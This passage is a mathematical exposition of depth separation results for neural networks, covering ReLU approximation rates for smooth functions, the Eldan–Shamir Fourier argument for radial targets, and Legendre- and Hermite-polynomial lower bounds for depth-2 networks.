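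No architecture can do much better than the deep one. Each layer multiplies the piece count by a factor of w + 1, which is at most 2^w, so a network with M neurons has at most 2^M pieces, however the neurons are arranged. An error of one millionth takes 274 pieces, which require at least 9 neurons. Liang and Srikant (2016), in *Why Deep Neural Networks for Function Approximation?*, generalize this bound by proving that every strongly convex function (one whose curvature stays above some positive constant) needs on the order of log(1/ε) neurons at any depth.

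### Products and polynomials

A network that can square can also multiply, because

xy = 2[((x + y)/2)² − (x/2)² − (y/2)²].

Three copies of the squaring network side by side, each with n waves, compute the product of two numbers in [0, 1] to within 4^−n. If either number is zero, two of the squares cancel and the third is zero, so the output is exactly zero.

Safran and Shamir use a different method, similar to long multiplication. They write x in binary with digits x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and closely approximate each digit with a shifted triangle wave followed by a steep ramp. For y between 0 and 1, the neuron ReLU(y/2^i + xᵢ − 1) outputs y/2^i if the digit is 1 and 0 if it is 0. These outputs sum to xy, except for the contribution of the omitted digits. The width and depth both grow like log(1/ε). Liang and Srikant use the same idea but allow threshold units alongside ReLUs, so their networks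 extract the digits exactly.

Repeated multiplication gives powers, and weighted sums of powers give polynomials. Liang and Srikant use on the order of q + log(q/ε) layers and q·log(q/ε) ReLUs to approximate, to within ε, a polynomial of degree q on [0, 1] whose coefficients have absolute values adding up to at most 1. Safran and Shamir's version covers any function that t additions and multiplications can approximate to within ε while keeping all intermediate values between −M and M. A network whose width and depth are at most a constant times t·log(1/ε) + t²·log M can approximate such a function to within 2ε.

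### From polynomials to smooth functions

How far this extends depends on how smooth the target is. Liang and Srikant assume that the j-th derivative has absolute value at most j! for every j up to about log₂(1/ε). A polynomial of degree about log₂(1/ε) is then accurate enough, and a network with on the order of log(1/ε) layers and log²(1/ε) ReLUs can compute it. One of their multivariate examples, the Gaussian bump exp(−‖x‖²/2) on the d-dimensional cube, takes on the order of log(d/ε) layers and d·log(d/ε) + log²(1/ε) ReLUs.

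Yarotsky assumes only that the target function has r bounded derivatives, for some fixed r. The construction divides the d-dimensional cube into cells of side about ε^(1/r), takes a Taylor polynomial of the target in each cell, and blends neighbouring polynomials by multiplying them with piecewise-linear bumps. Nearly all the bumps are zero at any given input, and the multiplication network returns exactly zero when one of its factors is zero, so distant cells contribute no error. There are about ε^(−d/r) cells, so the network has on the order of ε^(−d/r)·log(1/ε) weights and a depth of order log(1/ε).

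That is no longer logarithmic, and it can't be, because Yarotsky also proves that an architecture of logarithmic depth needs ε^(−d/r) weights, up to powers of log(1/ε), to approximate every function of this kind. Depth therefore gives an exponential advantage for polynomials and other very smooth functions, but a bounded number of derivatives is not enough.

The lower bounds for shallow networks require much less smoothness. Yarotsky's bound applies to every twice continuously differentiable function that isn't affine. Such a function curves along some line, and a ReLU network restricted to that line is piecewise linear, so the argument for the parabola also applies. A ReLU network of fixed depth k needs at least on the order of ε^(−1/(2(k−1))) neurons to approximate the function with a sup-norm error of ε.

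Safran and Shamir prove the corresponding bound for L2 error under the uniform distribution on the cube, which is stronger. Suppose the target's second derivative in some fixed direction is at least λ throughout a connected region of volume v. Then every ReLU network of depth k and width w has an L2 error of at least

c·λ²·v⁵/(2w)^(4k),

where c is a universal constant. Since w appears to a fixed power when k is fixed, widening the network can reduce the error only polynomially.

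When the target function has only finitely many bounded derivatives, these bounds don't always show that depth helps. They guarantee that Yarotsky's deep networks are smaller than depth-k networks for small enough ε only if d/r is below 1/(2(k−1)), where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of bounded derivatives. With ten inputs and k = 3, the target would need more than 40 bounded derivatives.

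### A gap in accuracy

To approximate x² to within ε, a deep network needs on the order of log(1/ε) neurons, while a network of fixed depth needs a power of 1/ε. If b is the number of correct binary digits required, the deep network grows in proportion to b, and a network of fixed depth k must grow like 2^(b/(2(k−1))). The gap grows exponentially with b, even though the target function and input dimension stay fixed.

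For x² on [0, 1], there is no gap between shallow and deep networks at constant accuracy. The variance of x² on this interval is 4/45, so the best piecewise linear function with p pieces leaves a fraction 1/(16p⁴) of the constant predictor's error. One straight line removes 15/16 of the error, and two pieces remove 255/256. But on a triangle wave with many teeth, a few pieces remove almost none of the error.

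This also holds for sums of squares in higher dimensions. A depth-2 network can approximate the average of x₁², …, x_d² one coordinate at a time, with about 0.35·d/√ε neurons for a sup-norm error of ε. That is polynomial in both d and 1/ε, so the family is easy for depth 2 even by the stricter of Venturi and colleagues' two standards. The theorems in this section separate two network sizes that both count as easy under either standard.

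The gap also depends on the ReLU. *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* attributes the logarithmic depth in Yarotsky's theorem to the difficulty of approximating x² with ReLUs, and this 2020 survey is right to single out the activation. If σ is smooth and σ″(b) is not zero, then

[σ(b + hx) + σ(b − hx) − 2σ(b)] / (h²σ″(b))

tends to x² as h shrinks. Two neurons at depth 2 therefore reach any accuracy, although their output weights grow like 1/h². For functions with r bounded derivatives, Yarotsky notes that depth-2 networks with smooth activations need about ε^(−d/r) neurons, which deep ReLU networks match up to logarithmic factors. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) likewise obtains optimal rates at constant depth with smooth activations. So a good part of what depth does here is to make up for the ReLU's lack of curvature.

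### How small the error can get

Yarotsky's 2016 construction left room for improvement because its weights vary continuously with the target function. Without that restriction, the only general lower bound on the number of weights was smaller. A ReLU network with W weights can produce every labelling of at most on the order of W² points. An architecture that approximates all functions with r bounded derivatives to within ε must be able to label about ε^(−d/r) grid points arbitrarily, because these functions include those with a small bump at each point labelled 1. Therefore W ≥ ε^(−d/(2r)), up to a constant factor, with an exponent half that of the construction.

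Very deep networks reach that limit. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) shows that networks with W weights, constant width and depth proportional to W approximate Lipschitz functions with error of order W^(−2/d), compared with W^(−1/d) for constant-depth networks whose weights vary continuously with the target function. Improving on W^(−1/d) requires depth that grows as a power of W and weights that change discontinuously with the target, so two nearly identical functions can need very different weights.

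*Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) then treated width and depth together. It gives an error of order (NL)^(−2r/d) for networks with width of order N·ln N and depth of order L·ln L. *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (Yang, 2024) extended this rate, up to logarithmic factors, to functions whose derivatives are bounded only on average.

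The exact rate came in October 2026. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, proves that networks of width of order N and depth of order L, with no weight larger than 1, achieve a sup-norm error of order

(N²L² log N)^(−r/d),

and that no network of that size can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if its weights grow polynomially with N. The network stores the target's Taylor coefficients as digits inside its weights. Earlier constructions spent many digits on each coefficient. Nagler stores only high-order differences between neighbouring coefficients, at one digit each. It remains open whether much larger weights could help when the depth grows faster than any power of the width.

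Width and depth enter this formula almost symmetrically, but a network of width N and depth L has about N²L weights. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the number of weights, while doubling the depth only doubles it, for nearly the same reduction in error. Depth has a larger advantage for analytic functions, which have convergent Taylor series around every point. *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) finds that depth matters more than width for these functions, and rules out an error that falls like e^(−NL).

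All of these rates get slower as the input dimension d grows. With 100 inputs and two bounded derivatives, the exponent r/d is 1/50. Halving the worst-case error then requires N²L² to grow by a factor of about 2^50, so the product of width and depth must grow by a factor of about 33 million.

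## Radial functions and the Fourier argument

Smooth targets such as x² separate deep networks from shallow ones only as the allowed error shrinks. Eldan and Shamir separated depth 3 from depth 2 at a fixed accuracy by letting the number of inputs grow instead. Their target is close to a radial function, which depends only on the length of the input vector.

### One direction per neuron

A depth-2 network of width k is a sum of k ridge functions,

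f(x) = f₁(⟨u₁, x⟩) + … + f_k(⟨u_k, x⟩),

where uᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of the i-th neuron's weights, and the one-variable function fᵢ absorbs its activation, bias and output weight. Eldan and Shamir prove their lower bound for every sum of this form in which no fᵢ grows faster than a polynomial. Each neuron may have a different activation, even one designed specially for the target.

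Sums of ridge functions are more expressive than they may seem. Boolean circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot compute the parity of d bits, but a depth-2 network with d + 1 threshold neurons can, because parity depends only on x₁ + … + x_d and is therefore a single ridge function. The squared length ‖x‖² = x₁² + … + x_d² is a sum of d ridge functions, one per coordinate.

Approximation becomes difficult for shallow networks when another function acts on that sum. A radial function h(‖x‖) varies in the same way along every direction from the origin, so no small set of directions stands out. In 2019, Safran and colleagues drew an indirect analogy to polytopes, which generally need exponentially many flat faces in d to approximate a sphere closely.

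A depth-3 network can approximate a radial function h(‖x‖) without this difficulty. The first hidden layer approximates each xᵢ² with a piecewise-linear function (or the equivalent for another activation). The weighted sums entering the second hidden layer combine these into an approximation of ‖x‖², and the second hidden layer approximates the one-variable function h(√z). If h has Lipschitz constant L and is zero outside [r, R], with r ≥ 1, a width of order d²R²L/(δ√r) is enough to stay within δ of the target everywhere. One factor of d comes from giving each coordinate its own neurons. The other comes from the errors in the d squares adding up, which means each square must be approximated d times more accurately.

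### What Eldan and Shamir proved

There are universal constants c, C > 0 such that, for every dimension d > C, some input distribution μ and some function g have these properties:

- g takes values between −2 and 2, is zero at every x longer than C√d, and a depth-3 network of width at most C·c_σ·d^(19/4) computes it;
- every depth-2 network of width at most c·e^(cd) has an L2 error of at least c under μ.

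The number c_σ depends only on the activation, and 3 is enough for the ReLU. The theorem also covers sigmoid and threshold neurons. It holds for depth-2 networks with weights of any size. For these standard activations, the depth-3 network needs only weights polynomial in d.

The exponent 19/4 comes from the depth-3 construction. The target is nonzero only for inputs whose length is of order √d, and its Lipschitz constant is of order d². R² therefore contributes d, L contributes d² and √r contributes d^(1/4), so the width is of order d²·d·d²/d^(1/4) = d^(19/4).

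### Functions as sums of waves

The lower bound relies on the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves. A wave in d dimensions has a frequency vector ξ. Its direction is the direction in which the wave varies, and its length is the number of cycles per unit of distance. The transform of f,

f̂(ξ) = ∫ f(x) e^(−2πi⟨x, ξ⟩) dx,

gives the strength of the wave with frequency ξ.

In the plane, the function cos(6πx₁) completes three cycles per unit along the first axis and is constant along the second. It has two frequencies, (3, 0) and (−3, 0), because a cosine is half the sum of two complex exponentials. Any function of x₁ alone consists of waves that vary only along the first axis, so all its frequencies lie on the horizontal line through the origin. The frequencies of a ridge function of x₁ + x₂ lie on the diagonal. The sum of these two ridge functions has frequencies only on those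 two lines. A radial function is unchanged by rotation, and so is its Fourier transform, so if it contains frequencies of length 3, it contains them equally in all directions.

The proof uses two standard facts about the Fourier transform. First, the integral of |f|² equals the integral of |f̂|², so the transform preserves L² distances between functions. Second, multiplying f by another function φ replaces each frequency of f with a scaled copy of φ̂ centered at that frequency. For example, in one dimension, the transform of sin(πx)/(πx) is 1 between −1/2 and 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying cos(6πx), which has frequencies 3 and −3, by this function gives a product whose transform is zero outside the intervals from 2.5 to 3.5 and from −3.5 to −2.5.

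### From squared error to tubes

Eldan and Shamir choose the input density φ², where φ is the inverse Fourier transform of the indicator of a ball B (the function that is 1 on B and 0 elsewhere). B is centred at the origin and has volume 1, so φ² integrates to 1, as a density must. The radius R_d of B lies between √d/5 and √d/2. With one input, φ is sin(πx)/(πx), as in the example.

Let F be the transform of fφ and G the transform of gφ, for a network f and a target g. The L2 error is then

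E(f(x) − g(x))² = ∫ (f(x)φ(x) − g(x)φ(x))² dx = ∫ |F(ξ) − G(ξ)|² dξ.

A depth-2 network of width k has all its frequencies on k lines through the origin. Multiplication by φ smears them over the ball B, which thickens each line into a tube of radius R_d. So F is exactly zero outside k tubes, one per neuron, whatever the weights and activations. (A ReLU grows without limit and has no ordinary Fourier transform, so the formal proof uses generalized functions. The assumption of at most polynomial growth guarantees that these exist.)

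In high dimension, the tubes cover almost none of the space far from the origin. A point z on the sphere of radius 2R_d lies in the tube along u if its distance from the line is at most R_d. This requires |⟨z, u⟩| ≥ √3·R_d, which means the angle between z and the line is at most 30 degrees. The tube therefore contains a third of the circle in two dimensions, 13% of the sphere in three, 0.06% in ten, and a fraction of about 1.5 × 10^−31 in a hundred. The share falls roughly like 2^−d, and it is smaller still on larger spheres because the tube keeps its thickness while the sphere grows.

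Now let g be radial. Since φ is radial too, G spreads its mass evenly over each sphere, and the k tubes can cover at most a fraction k·p_d of any sphere of radius 2R_d or more, where p_d is the share of one tube at radius 2R_d. Whatever lies outside the tubes counts fully as error, because F is zero there. Therefore

E(f(x) − g(x))² ≥ (1 − k·p_d)·M,

where M is the integral of |G|² over all frequencies longer than 2R_d. Eldan and Shamir get to the same conclusion by bounding the inner product of F and G. With 100 inputs, even 10^30 neurons leave at least 85% of M.

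To be hard, the target needs high frequencies in exponentially many directions. The function cos(2000πx₁) has frequencies of length 1000, but one tube contains them all, so high frequencies alone are not enough. Low frequencies are not enough even in many directions, because every tube contains the whole ball of radius R_d around the origin.

### Signed shells

The remaining step is to find a radial target for which M does not shrink as d grows. Eldan and Shamir start from the indicator of a thin spherical shell with inner radius ℓ and thickness t. The integral of its squared transform equals the shell's volume, which is proportional to t. At any fixed frequency, the transform is an integral over the shell, so it is at most proportional to t, and its square is at most proportional to t². The share of the squared transform's integral that comes from low frequencies therefore shrinks as the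 shell gets thinner. The share from frequencies below 2R_d is at most about 20·dℓt. When ℓ is of order √d, a thickness of order d^(−3/2) is small enough for at least half of the integral to come from frequencies above 2R_d.

The construction uses on the order of d² such shells to cover the lengths from α√d to 2α√d, where α is a large constant. Eldan and Shamir discard the shells where φ is close to zero. On each remaining shell φ is nearly constant, so multiplying by it hardly changes the shape, and at least a quarter of the mass stays at high frequency.

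If one simply added up the shells, neighbours would merge into thick shells and lose much of their high-frequency mass. So each shell gets a sign, and the target is

g̃(x) = ε₁g₁(x) + … + ε_N g_N(x),

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 and gᵢ is the indicator of a shell, or zero if the shell was discarded. To choose the signs, imagine flipping a fair coin for each. The high-frequency mass of the sum contains a term for every shell and a cross term for every pair. The cross terms average to zero over the coin flips, so the average mass is the sum of the individual masses, which is at least a quarter of the total. Some choice of signs must do at least as well as the average. The proof does not identify which.

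The total is the probability that an input lands on one of the remaining shells, and Eldan and Shamir show that it is at least 0.003/α. That makes the guaranteed error small in absolute terms. However, g̃ is ±1 on those shells and 0 elsewhere, so always predicting 0 gives an L2 error equal to this probability. A depth-2 network of less than exponential width still has at least about a quarter of that error.

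g̃ jumps at the edges of the shells, but a ReLU network is continuous, so Eldan and Shamir replace the jumps with ramps of slope up to order d². This changes the target by an L2 error of at most 3/(α²√d). They then build a depth-3 network for the smoothed version. That network is the function g in the theorem, and it is close enough to g̃ that the lower bound still applies.

The function must oscillate rapidly because the tubes require high frequencies. Thin shells supply these frequencies, and the shells' alternating signs stop them from cancelling. Safran and colleagues observed in 2024 that the superposition forces both the Lipschitz constant and the number of oscillations to grow polynomially with d. This growth is still mild compared with the exponentially steep triangle wave.

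### Why the inputs need heavy tails

The input distribution matters as much as the target. Because the weights have no limit, F has to be exactly zero outside the tubes. Otherwise, huge weights could amplify even small values there into something useful. Gaussian inputs would cause this problem because φ and its Fourier transform would both be Gaussian, giving every tube a small nonzero tail that extends to all frequencies.

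If the Fourier transform of φ is exactly zero outside a ball, φ is analytic and cannot vanish on any open region, so the inputs must spread over the whole of space. The spread is extreme for Eldan and Shamir's φ, because the sharp edge of the ball B makes φ decay slowly. For large T, the probability that an input is longer than T falls only like √d/(5T), so the average length is infinite. In dimension 100, about one input in a hundred is longer than 200.

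With such tails, every depth-2 ReLU network with unbounded output has infinite L2 error. Its output grows linearly over a whole cone of directions, so its squared error there grows like the square of the input's length, while the density of lengths falls only like the inverse square.

Safran explains why the distribution cannot be cut off at some large radius, even though little probability lies beyond it and the target is zero there. A network with unrestricted weights can grow arbitrarily fast, so its squared error may lie entirely in the part that was cut off. A network with infinite error under the full distribution might fit the target well inside the radius, and the theorem would not rule it out.

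Proving an exponential bound for bounded inputs without restricting the weights was still a major open problem when Safran and colleagues wrote in 2019. The existing exponential bounds for bounded inputs all limited the shallow network's weights. Safran's 2026 theorem does not limit the weights, but it places the inputs at exponential distance from the origin. Whether a polynomial radius is enough remains open.

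Safran and Shamir prove a weaker result for bounded inputs without Fourier analysis. They consider max(0, ‖x‖₁ − 1), where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. A depth-3 network of width 2d computes this function exactly. The function bends along the whole surface ‖x‖₁ = 1, while a depth-2 ReLU network bends only along hyperplanes, each of which passes close to only a small part of that surface. For a suitable distribution of bounded inputs, a depth-2 network therefore requires at least about 1/ε neurons to reach an L2 error of order ε², up to logarithmic factors, until 1/ε becomes exponential in d. As with x², the gap between the two depths grows with the required accuracy. They conjecture that the true requirement is much larger.

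### Balls and ellipsoids

The target g̃ is an artificial function, a signed sum of d² shells, but it is built from balls. The shell between radii a and b is the ball of radius b with the ball of radius a removed. So g̃ is a signed sum of ball indicators, and if depth-2 networks could easily approximate all of those, they could easily approximate g̃ too.

Safran and Shamir turn this into a lower bound for a single ball. Suppose that, for every input distribution, some depth-2 network of modest width approximated the indicator of the unit ball with an L2 error of at most ε. Rescaling the inputs turns the unit ball into a ball of any other radius, and a network can do this by rescaling its first-layer weights. For each ball in the sum, some network would then approximate the indicator with error at most ε under Eldan and Shamir's distribution. The n shells give 2n balls, and placing their networks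 side by side gives one depth-2 network for g̃.

The root-mean-square error of a sum is at most the sum of the root-mean-square errors, so the combined network has a root-mean-square error of at most 2n√ε and an L2 error of at most 4n²ε. By Eldan and Shamir's theorem, the L2 error is above a constant unless the width is exponential. Since n is of order d², ε must be at least c/d⁴ for some constant c. The argument works for every ellipsoid too, because an invertible affine map turns it into a ball and the first layer can also apply that map.

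The simpler target gives a weaker result. Its error threshold, c/d⁴, shrinks as d grows, so the result does not establish a separation at constant accuracy. With 100 inputs, the threshold is c divided by 100 million. The hard distribution also depends on the ball. It is one of the stretched copies of Eldan and Shamir's distribution, but the proof by contradiction does not identify which one.

At depth 3, polynomial width is enough for these distributions. The network computes the squared length of the input, then applies a steep ramp in place of the jump. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) instead derives lower bounds for ball indicators from the failure of low-degree polynomials, and examines whether training can learn these indicators.

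### Targets without radial symmetry

Radial functions have the form h(q(x₁) + … + q(x_d)) with q(x) = x². Venturi and colleagues keep this form but take q(x) = max(0, x), with a fast wave for h. Their explicit example is

f(x) = exp(2πi·d²·(max(0, x₁) + … + max(0, x_d))).

The function takes complex values of absolute value 1, and its real part is a cosine. A depth-3 network can compute the sum exactly with d ReLUs in the first hidden layer and approximate a wave in one variable with the second. For any error ε, width polynomial in d and 1/ε is enough.

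With two inputs, d² is 4, and the function is a different wave on each quadrant of the plane. Its frequency is (4, 4) where both inputs are positive, (4, 0) or (0, 4) where only one is, and (0, 0) where neither is. With d inputs, there are 2^d regions, and their frequencies are the corners of a d-dimensional cube with side length d². The corners are so far apart that a narrow tube through the origin can pass close to only a few of them, so each neuron captures only an exponentially small part of the function.

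The input coordinates are independent, each with density (3/2)·(sin(πx)/(πx))⁴. As in Eldan and Shamir's proof, the transform of φ is zero outside a bounded region, here a cube, so a depth-2 network again lives on tubes. The waves do not have perfectly sharp frequencies, because each one stops abruptly at the edge of its region. Allowing for this blur, Venturi and colleagues show that every depth-2 network of width N has an L2 error of at least

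1 − 1300·N·d²·0.75^d.

The bound has explicit constants, so we can calculate when it takes effect. With 52 inputs or fewer, the bound is negative even for a single neuron. With 100 inputs, an error below 1/2 requires at least about 120,000 neurons, and with 200 inputs, at least about 9 × 10^16.

The bound is also stronger than Eldan and Shamir's in one respect. The constant function 0 has an L2 error of 1 on this target, so a depth-2 network of polynomial width can improve on it by only an exponentially small amount. Eldan and Shamir's argument does not rule out a shallow network that removes up to about three quarters of the constant's error.

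The general theorem allows different weights on the coordinates, as long as enough of them are large. With the same density, more than 79% of the coordinates must oscillate at a rate of order d² or faster. The most direct analogue of Eldan and Shamir's density would use the square of sin(πx)/(πx) instead of the fourth power, but the proof needs |φ| to have a finite integral, and with the square that integral is infinite.

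Venturi and colleagues also show that, without heavy tails and fast oscillation, depth-2 networks can efficiently approximate depth-3 networks to constant accuracy. Suppose the inputs stay within a constant radius, the activations have bounded slope, the absolute weights into each neuron add up to at most a constant, and the depth-3 network's first hidden layer has width polynomial in d. Then for every fixed error ε, a depth-2 network of width polynomial in d approximates the depth-3 network to within ε for all such inputs.

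To prove this, they approximate the first layer's activations by sums of waves and the second layer's by polynomials. The product of two waves is another wave, whose frequency is the sum of the two. Expanding a polynomial of degree q in p waves therefore gives a sum of about p^q waves, each of which is a ridge function, so the second layer is no longer needed. For fixed q this number is polynomial in p, but the exponent q must grow as the error ε shrinks. Venturi and colleagues left open whether removing only one of the two conditions, heavy tails or growing oscillation, makes their targets easy to approximate.

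## High-degree functions on spheres and under Gaussian inputs

Eldan and Shamir's proof measures oscillation by frequency and requires heavy-tailed inputs. Another method measures oscillation by polynomial degree and works for inputs that lie on a sphere or are Gaussian. It splits a symmetric target function into parts of different degrees and shows that a single neuron has almost no correlation with the high-degree parts.

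### A target on two spheres

The method comes from Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*. The input is a pair of vectors x and x′, drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions, so the network has 2d inputs. The target depends only on their inner product:

F(x, x′) = f(⟨x, x′⟩).

A first-layer neuron computes σ(⟨w, x⟩ + ⟨w′, x′⟩ + b), so it depends on x only through ⟨v, x⟩ and on x′ only through ⟨v′, x′⟩, where v and v′ are the unit vectors in the directions of w and w′. The target has no preferred directions, because rotating x and x′ together leaves it unchanged.

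The target F depends only on the length of x + x′, because x and x′ have length 1 and so ‖x + x′‖² = 2 + 2⟨x, x′⟩. In 2019 Safran and colleagues used this to extend Daniely's lower bound to the radial function sin(2πd³‖z‖²) by substituting z = (x + x′)/2.

A depth-3 network can therefore approximate the target as it would any other radial function. If f has Lipschitz constant L, Daniely's construction stays within ε of the target everywhere with width 16d²L/ε.

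### Legendre polynomials and harmonics

The inner product t = ⟨x, x′⟩ has the same distribution as a single coordinate of a random point on the sphere, with density proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). Its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.1 in dimension 100.

The Legendre polynomials for dimension d are the orthogonal polynomials for this distribution, meaning that the average of Pᵢ(t)Pⱼ(t) is zero whenever i and j differ. They start with P₀ = 1 and P₁ = t, and continue by the rule

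Pₙ(t) = [(2n + d − 4)·t·Pₙ₋₁(t) − (n − 1)·Pₙ₋₂(t)] / (n + d − 3).

Every Pₙ equals 1 at t = 1 and stays between −1 and 1 on the whole interval. The average of Pₙ(t)² is 1/N(d, n), where

N(d, n) = (2n + d − 2)·(n + d − 3)! / (n!·(d − 2)!).

N(d, n) is the number of independent spherical harmonics of degree n. These are the functions on the sphere that come from polynomials of degree n and are orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree. They are the sphere's counterpart to waves of a given frequency. On a circle there are two for each n ≥ 1, cos(nθ) and sin(nθ). On a sphere in three dimensions there are 2n + 1. In 100 dimensions there are 100 of degree 1, 5,049 of degree 2 and about 42 trillion of degree 10.

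### How little one neuron correlates with the target

Fix a degree n, write N for N(d, n), and for each unit vector v let

Z_v(x) = √N·Pₙ(⟨v, x⟩).

The factor √N makes the average square of Z_v equal to 1. For two directions v and v′, a standard identity says that

E Z_v(x)·Z_v′(x) = Pₙ(⟨v, v′⟩).

The target's degree-n part is a multiple of H(x, x′) = √N·Pₙ(⟨x, x′⟩), which also has average square 1. The part of a neuron with degree n in both x and x′ is a multiple of Z_v(x)·Z_v′(x′). The neuron's products of different degrees in x and x′ have zero correlation with every function of ⟨x, x′⟩, so they can only add error.

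To find the correlation between H and the neuron's part, hold x fixed and average over x′. As a function of x′, H(x, x′) is just Z_x(x′), so the identity gives

E H(x, x′)·Z_v′(x′) = Pₙ(⟨x, v′⟩) = Z_v′(x)/√N.

Now multiply by Z_v(x), average over x and apply the identity again:

E H(x, x′)·Z_v(x)·Z_v′(x′) = Pₙ(⟨v, v′⟩)/√N.

Since Pₙ never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the correlation is at most 1/√N, whatever the neuron's directions. This limit is weak in three dimensions, where the correlation can still reach 0.007 at degree 10,000. In 100 dimensions, it is at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ at degree 10.

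### From correlation to squared error

Let A² be the smallest squared L2 error in approximating f(t) by a polynomial of degree below n. Because the Legendre polynomials are orthogonal, A² is also the sum of the mean squares of f's Legendre components of degree n and above.

Let G = g₁ + … + g_r be a depth-2 network with r neurons, and write ‖gⱼ‖ for the root-mean-square size of the j-th neuron, including its output weight. (The output bias counts as one more term.) Removing all parts of degree below n from both F and G can only reduce the error. Expanding the square of what remains gives A², minus twice the correlation between the two functions, plus a term that is never negative. Each neuron contributes at most A‖gⱼ‖/√N to the correlation, since N(d, n) only grows with the degree. Therefore

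E(G − F)² ≥ A² − 2A·(‖g₁‖ + … + ‖g_r‖)/√N(d, n).

If no neuron has size above M, a network needs at least A√N/(4M) neurons to reduce the error to A²/2. Proving an exponential lower bound this way therefore requires a target whose A² stays above a constant at a degree n where N(d, n) is very large.

### Counting sign changes against a polynomial

Daniely takes f(t) = sin(πd³t) and n = d². To show that no polynomial of degree at most d² comes close to f, it is enough to consider t between −1/√d and 1/√d, where the density of t is at least √d/(2πe) for large d.

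On this range the sine passes through 2d^(5/2) half-cycles, alternating between positive and negative. The polynomial has at most d² zeros, far fewer than the number of half-cycles, so it keeps the same sign over long runs of them. Within each run the sine has the opposite sign on about every other half-cycle. Daniely counts at least d^(5/2) − d² half-cycles with opposite signs. On each of these, q is at least as far from the sine as zero is, so the average squared error is at least 1/2. Multiplying by the density gives

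A² ≥ (1/(4πe))·(1 − 1/√d).

For d ≥ 25 this is at least 0.023. The best constant predictor has an error of about 1/2, so the guaranteed error is only about 5% of that baseline, but it does not shrink as d grows.

### What the bound gives

N(d, d²) grows like (ed)^d, up to polynomial factors. If all weights and biases are at most 2^d in absolute value, a ReLU neuron has size at most (1 + 2√d)·4^d. For large d, the square root of N(d, d²) is far larger than this bound, so a depth-2 network needs at least 2^(c·d·log d) neurons for some constant c > 0. A depth-3 network of width 16πd⁵/ε can approximate the function to within ε in sup norm, with no weight above 2πd³.

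For d = 100, which means 200 inputs, √N is about 1.9 × 10^119 and M is about 3.4 × 10^61. A depth-2 network then needs at least 2 × 10^56 neurons to get the error below A²/2 ≈ 0.013. The depth-3 construction reaches the same error with a width of about 4 × 10^12, which is polynomial in d but still large.

An exponential bound can also hold for a target that oscillates more slowly. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) replaces Daniely's sine, which has d^(5/2) cycles between −1/√d and 1/√d, with a sawtooth that has 3d. Polynomials of degree below 2d still approximate the sawtooth with an error above a fixed constant, and N(d, 2d) is greater than 2^d for large d. The networks in that paper can be infinitely wide, but the total size of their weights is limited.

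### Gaussian inputs and averaging over rotations

Inputs on a pair of spheres are unusual. *Depth separation for neural networks under Gaussian measure* (Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira, 2026) adapts the proof to radial targets with standard Gaussian inputs, whose d coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

For Gaussian inputs, the Hermite polynomials replace the Legendre polynomials. They begin 1, t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t, and are orthogonal when t is a standard Gaussian. With d inputs, we multiply Hermite polynomials of the separate coordinates, and their degrees add. A ridge function g(⟨v, x⟩) is a weighted sum of the terms hₙ(⟨v, x⟩), where hₙ is the n-th Hermite polynomial and each term has degree exactly n.

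A radial target has the same correlation with g(⟨v, x⟩) for every direction v, so it also has that correlation with the average of g(⟨v, x⟩) over all directions. Averaging makes the function much smaller. For example, x₁² − 1 has variance 2, but its average over all directions, ‖x‖²/d − 1, has variance 2/d.

At degree n the shrinkage follows from a simple fact about Hermite polynomials: the correlation between hₙ(⟨v, x⟩) and hₙ(⟨v′, x⟩) is ⟨v, v′⟩ⁿ. The variance of the average over directions is the average of these correlations over random pairs v and v′. So averaging multiplies the variance by

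Kₙ = E V₁ⁿ = [1·3·5 ⋯ (n − 1)] / [d(d + 2) ⋯ (d + n − 2)] for even n,

where V₁ is the first coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere. For odd n the average is zero. The correlation between a ridge function and a radial target at degree n is therefore at most √Kₙ, which takes the place of 1/√N in Daniely's proof.

The remaining steps carry over. Let n be even, let A² be the total average square of the target's parts of degree n and above, and suppose that no neuron has root-mean-square size above M. If a depth-2 network with r neurons has an L2 error of at most A²/2, then

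r ≥ A/(4M√Kₙ).

In dimension 100, the moment Kₙ and the resulting bound for A = M = 1 are:

| Degree n | Kₙ | Minimum number of neurons, 1/(4√Kₙ) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.8 × 10^−8 | 900 |
| 20 | 2.8 × 10^−12 | 150,000 |
| 50 | 3.2 × 10^−21 | 4.4 × 10^9 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10^−30 | 2.0 × 10^14 |

Bortolotto and colleagues use the estimate K_d ≤ 2^(−d/2), which leads to a width of order 2^(d/4)/M. The exact value of K_d is much smaller. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of the fraction by 2·4 ⋯ (d − 2) turns them into (d − 1)! and 2^(d−1)·(d − 1)!, so K_d = 2^(−(d−1)). With this value, the theorem gives a width of order 2^(d/2)/M, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

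### A radial sine wave

Bortolotto and colleagues apply the theorem with n = d to the target

F(x) = sin(4π√d·‖x‖²).

For Gaussian inputs, ‖x‖²/d is usually within about 1/√d of 1. The sine passes through 8d half-cycles as ‖x‖²/d goes from 1 − 1/√d to 1 + 1/√d. A radial polynomial of degree below d in the inputs is a polynomial of degree below d/2 in ‖x‖², so it has fewer than d/2 zeros in this range. The sign-change count then shows that A² stays above a constant, which is about 0.006 in the proof. The exponential bound therefore applies only to networks with an error below about 0.003, whereas the best constant predictor has an error of about 1/2.

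Suppose a depth-2 network has 100 inputs and every output weight, bias and first-layer weight vector has size at most 100. Each neuron's root-mean-square size is then at most about 14,000. With the exact value of K_d, the network needs about a billion neurons to get below that error.

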